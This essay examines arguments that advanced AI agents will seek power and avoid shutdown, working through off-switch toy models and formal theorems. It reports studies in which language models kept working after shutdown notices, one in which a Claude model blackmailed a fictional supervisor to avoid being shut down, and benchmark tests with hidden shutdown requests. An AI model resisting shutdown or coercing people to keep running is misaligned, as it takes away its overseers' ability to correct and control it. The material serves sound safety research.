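| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Agents are likely to pursue the means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Hardly anyone tries to rule the world |

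Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. We therefore have to know something about what else agents value before we can show that they will pursue a means. To show that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe, we have to show that they would accept the loss of human control to get it.

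### An off switch in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the corridor stands on A, where its value is 8.1 at a discount factor of 0.9. With probability g, its designer will switch it off before it moves again. The agent can prevent this by using one move to disable the switch.

Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − g) × 8.1, and disabling it is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The agent disables the switch only if g is above 10 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Staying on helps the agent in every case, but it acts to stay on only when the expected loss from being switched off is greater than what it loses by using a move to disable the switch.

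In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the same point about wealth. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take and would probably fail. Some people reply that these drawbacks will be much smaller for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's goals. His answer is only partly convincing, because the chance of failure falls with ability whatever the goal is, and an agent that could disable the switch without losing a move would do so however small g was.

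A competing goal can remove the incentive to disable the switch. If the reward function subtracts 8 for disabling it, the agent never does so, even if shutdown is certain. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the button is or isn't pressed but not about its own tampering, which rules out a penalty for tampering. Under this and five other assumptions, the agent reliably prevents shutdown if it prefers what it expects to do while running, and reliably causes shutdown if it prefers what would follow shutdown.

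In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much we can learn about real agents from this theorem. His dog would rather eat the unpleasant things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer to continue its task, yet prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

Whether developers can train such a preference reliably is a separate question. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes seriously the possibility that this isn't very hard, since developers can train against power-seeking, whereas evolution often selected for it in people. Carlsmith still expects that, by default, the behaviour of systems that plan strategically towards flawed objectives will reflect incentives to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that an agent might behave well in training only because it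 predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. The penalty of 8 would then deter the agent only while it was supervised, and we could not tell from its good behaviour in training whether it had the preference or was just avoiding the penalty.

### What random goals favour

Gallow grants that an agent's goals are a random draw and works out what follows by giving every possible future a random desirability. All futures have the same average desirability, values above it are as likely as values equally far below it, and knowing how much the agent likes one future doesn't help predict how much it likes the others.

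In a single decision between any two options with different consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on if each leads to a fixed result. Gallow finds three biases when there are more options or further choices to come.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose it can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others. Each outcome's desirability is drawn at random from the same normal distribution. The agent chooses each certain outcome in about 35 per cent of cases and the coin toss in about 30 per cent. The coin toss's expected desirability is the average of two random values, so it is less likely to be exceptionally high.

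The agent is also more likely to keep its present goals. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, but can first change its goals so that it will certainly choose a. Keeping its goals gives it the better of two futures, while changing them gives it only one. If the three futures have independent random values, keeping its goals is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes that rationality favours keeping goals at all, arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to be instrumentally rational.

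Finally, the agent is biased towards actions that leave it more choices later. If someone offers it a different prize each day for ten days and the game ends when it takes one, it takes the first prize only one time in ten.

Gallow shows that keeping choices open can conflict with self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose between two further outcomes. If the values again follow a normal distribution, the agent plays in about 65 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent if the gun were not loaded. The risk of death makes little difference because a random set of goals makes death no worse, on average, than any other outcome.

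Gallow also stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. So even if one of these biases made an agent somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it would not follow that extermination was likely.

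### Comparing amounts of power

The strongest recent defence of convergence is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney also gives the agent random goals, but measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. The agent may still not choose it, because the extra lotteries may not serve its goals. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, almost every agent chooses it, because the agent can then make whatever it wants slightly more probable. Money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect.

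Survival fits this account well. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, so it keeps the lottery it would have had if destroyed and usually gains others. Gallow reaches a different answer because he counts being alive and idle as a different outcome from being destroyed, and random goals may favour either. The three lights in the shutdown state raised the same issue of which differences matter to an agent's goals. Tarsney's description is better for an agent that wants paperclips and is indifferent to its own existence. Most tasks that developers set are about results in the world, which favours Tarsney, but that is a claim about agents' real goals and no longer follows from ignorance of them.

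Tarsney proves a limit to his own argument. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
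| Finds one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. We can't predict which situation a random agent would choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and always predict the more likely choice.

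The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent values its favourite outcome at 0.9 and its present prospects at 0.5, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power would leave it with nothing. It makes the attempt if the chance of failure is below 44 per cent. If it values its present prospects at 0.8, the chance of failure must be below 11 per cent.

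Convergence is therefore most informative about agents that have a good chance of near-total control. Tarsney thinks it may reveal little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for such control and seeking power is risky. His theorems don't address the empirical question of whether future systems will have that chance. He also leaves open whether those systems' goals will be anything like random.

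Still, Tarsney sets a lower bar for concern than Gallow does. He writes that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow would reply that the even chance depends on the choice the agent faces, and that with many options the chance of any particular one may be far lower.

### Goals that training leaves open

Turner and colleagues treated highly intelligent agents as optimal and expected later work to extend their results to learned behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) took a step in this direction by showing that a decision-making procedure need only be retargetable for the tendency to seek power to arise, meaning that changing its settings, such as the rewards it aims at, can redirect its choices.

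Krakovna and Kramar (2023) build on that result in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, where they examine how training changes the count. They call every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal a training-compatible goal. In CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are training-compatible.

Suppose an agent trained in the corridor finds itself in an unfamiliar building. It can enter a shutdown state or go to any of nine tiles, and it can stay on whichever tile it chooses. Its behaviour in the corridor is compatible with any rewards for these ten states. Take a training-compatible goal that makes shutdown best. If we swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of any tile, going to that tile becomes better than shutting down. The new goal is still training-compatible because the corridor's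 rewards haven't changed. Each goal that makes shutdown best therefore has nine counterparts that don't, so avoiding shutdown is better under at least 90 per cent of training-compatible goals. With n tiles, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

The assumptions behind this figure make shutdown unattractive. Krakovna and Kramar's agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but can collect a tile's reward at every step. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying on a tile is worth ten times its reward. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is best in about one in ten billion cases. If the shutdown state also gave its reward at every step, as it does in Turner and colleagues' map, it would be best in one case in ten. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, whereas an agent that lost reward on every tile would shut down at once.

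The paper lists these simplifications and two others that matter more for real systems. One is that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it met in training. The other is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. If developers included shutdown in training and rewarded the agent for it, the shutdown state's reward could no longer be swapped, and the argument would not apply.

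Thorstad's best objection to counting arguments also targets the random draw. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshuffled values that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime. He suggests that a superintelligent agent could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if most permutations of its values favour staying on.

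Krakovna and Kramar's version partly answers this, because it permutes only the values that training left undetermined. But agents that learn usually value new things by their resemblance to familiar ones. The maze agents that hoarded keys had learned a wrong goal closely related to the right one. If training errors are usually like this, n/(n + 1) is a poor estimate of how often agents avoid shutdown. The agents' mistakes would depend on what had been useful in training, and staying on is useful in almost any training task. That would be a better argument for concern than the count, although it needs evidence about particular training methods.

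Thorstad's second objection works like the example of the three lights. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or capable agents would see that its states are all much the same and treat it like a single shutdown state. Thorstad finds the second option more plausible, but it means that the number of states doesn't determine what agents will prefer.

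A defender can reply that goals usually concern what an agent can change outside Dreamland. This seems right, but the conclusion then depends on a view about which goals agents will actually have.

### From staying on to taking control

Even an agent that avoids shutdown need not try to control people. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues' theorem mainly concerns whether an agent with catastrophic aims would let anyone stop it. It doesn't show that agents will have such aims. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they give little argument for this. In their sense, an agent gains power when it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be saving whales or drinking green tea.

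Tarsney illustrates the gap with a group of friends ordering pizza. Each is so deferential that he would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power, at least in part, when they want different things and won't defer to one another. The Bit Universe comes closer to what the argument requires because its agents take resources from people, but those people don't resist.

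Thorstad argues that an agent would accept catastrophe in pursuit of its goals only if it gave far too little weight to what happens to people, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed everything they stood to lose. A slight error in its goals, such as caring a little too much about green tea, would not be enough. He doubts that language models' goals will be that badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. Like its answer about keys and chests, this is weak evidence of how it would act during a long task.

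### Models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that their next request for a problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) still answered later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should comply even if this interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

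Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when the prompt explained that complying meant continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the prompt said the shutdown was happening because the developers were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after reading that, so this result is evidence against the models valuing self-preservation as an end in itself.

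The result is weaker evidence about staying on as a means. A model told to finish a set of problems has to keep running to finish them, just as the coffee robot does. If the model misread which instruction took priority, it stayed on as a means of doing as it was told. If it understood that shutdown took priority, it put the task above a direct order. The effect of clearer wording suggests that misreading explains much of the behaviour, but Grok 4's rate of 67 per cent is hard to attribute to ambiguity alone.

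Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that we can learn much about catastrophe from this. The maths test covered one task, nothing harmful was at stake in it, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model.

In a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Claude 4, an Anthropic model, had access to invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Unlike carrying on with maths problems, this was malicious and harmed someone, though the person was fictional. But the emails gave the model both a reason to blackmail the supervisor and the means to do it, so the test shows what a model can do under pressure but doesn't measure how often one would do it in ordinary work.

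### Requests to stop in the middle of a task

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of situations. It inserted a shutdown request partway through records of AI agents or developers at work and measured how a model responded. The records covered 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). With six wordings of the request, ten interruption points and seven models, there were 63,000 tests.

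When asked to shut down, a model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In separate runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. The models were supposed to ignore these hidden requests. On Terminal-Bench, the models differed widely.

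| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

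Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the request. It ignored almost every hidden request, and carried on in nearly a quarter of the tests where it couldn't check. This looks more like caution about who is giving orders than a wish to keep running. Qwen often gave the same reason for refusing, although it rarely used the signature check when it had one.

Doubt about the source of the request can't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures, or a little under 1 per cent of all tests, came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of the failures were probably slips, since in 18.5 per cent of them the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

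A second program sorted the models' explanations. On SWE-chat, the most common was that the task took priority (26 per cent of failures), followed by suspicion of the request (21 per cent). On SWE-bench, 14 per cent mentioned that the work was nearly finished, and about half gave no reason. Some models treated a warning about their token budget, the amount of text they may process, as a deadline and hurried to finish, although it was an instruction to stop. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish its underlying motivation.

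The wordings are a better test of motive. A model that keeps running to finish its task should be more willing to stop once the task is cancelled, but cancellation should make little difference if the model values running for its own sake. In the main tests, a message that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the lowest failure rate in all three collections. This supports the view that the models kept running as a means of finishing the task. It is not decisive, because the messages also differed in tone and urgency, and in the runs without a signature check, a human overseer's order to halt produced the lowest rate.

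An agent close to its goal has more to lose by stopping, so failures might be expected to rise when the request comes later in the task. On SWE-bench they rose from 0.3 per cent early in the task to 1.2 per cent at the end, but on Terminal-Bench they peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and then fell to 1.9 per cent, largely because Qwen became less suspicious.

These rates measure how models responded to a request, not whether they could have prevented a shutdown. In the two benchmark collections, the researchers replayed earlier records and didn't carry out any commands the models gave. In most failures there, the model ignored the request and issued its next command. Disabling the switch in the corridor requires much more, because the agent has to see the switch as an obstacle and act against it.

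Shutdown tests also don't measure whether agents seek access or resources. Researchers could test this by varying how much extra access would help with a task and checking whether models seek it more often when it helps more.
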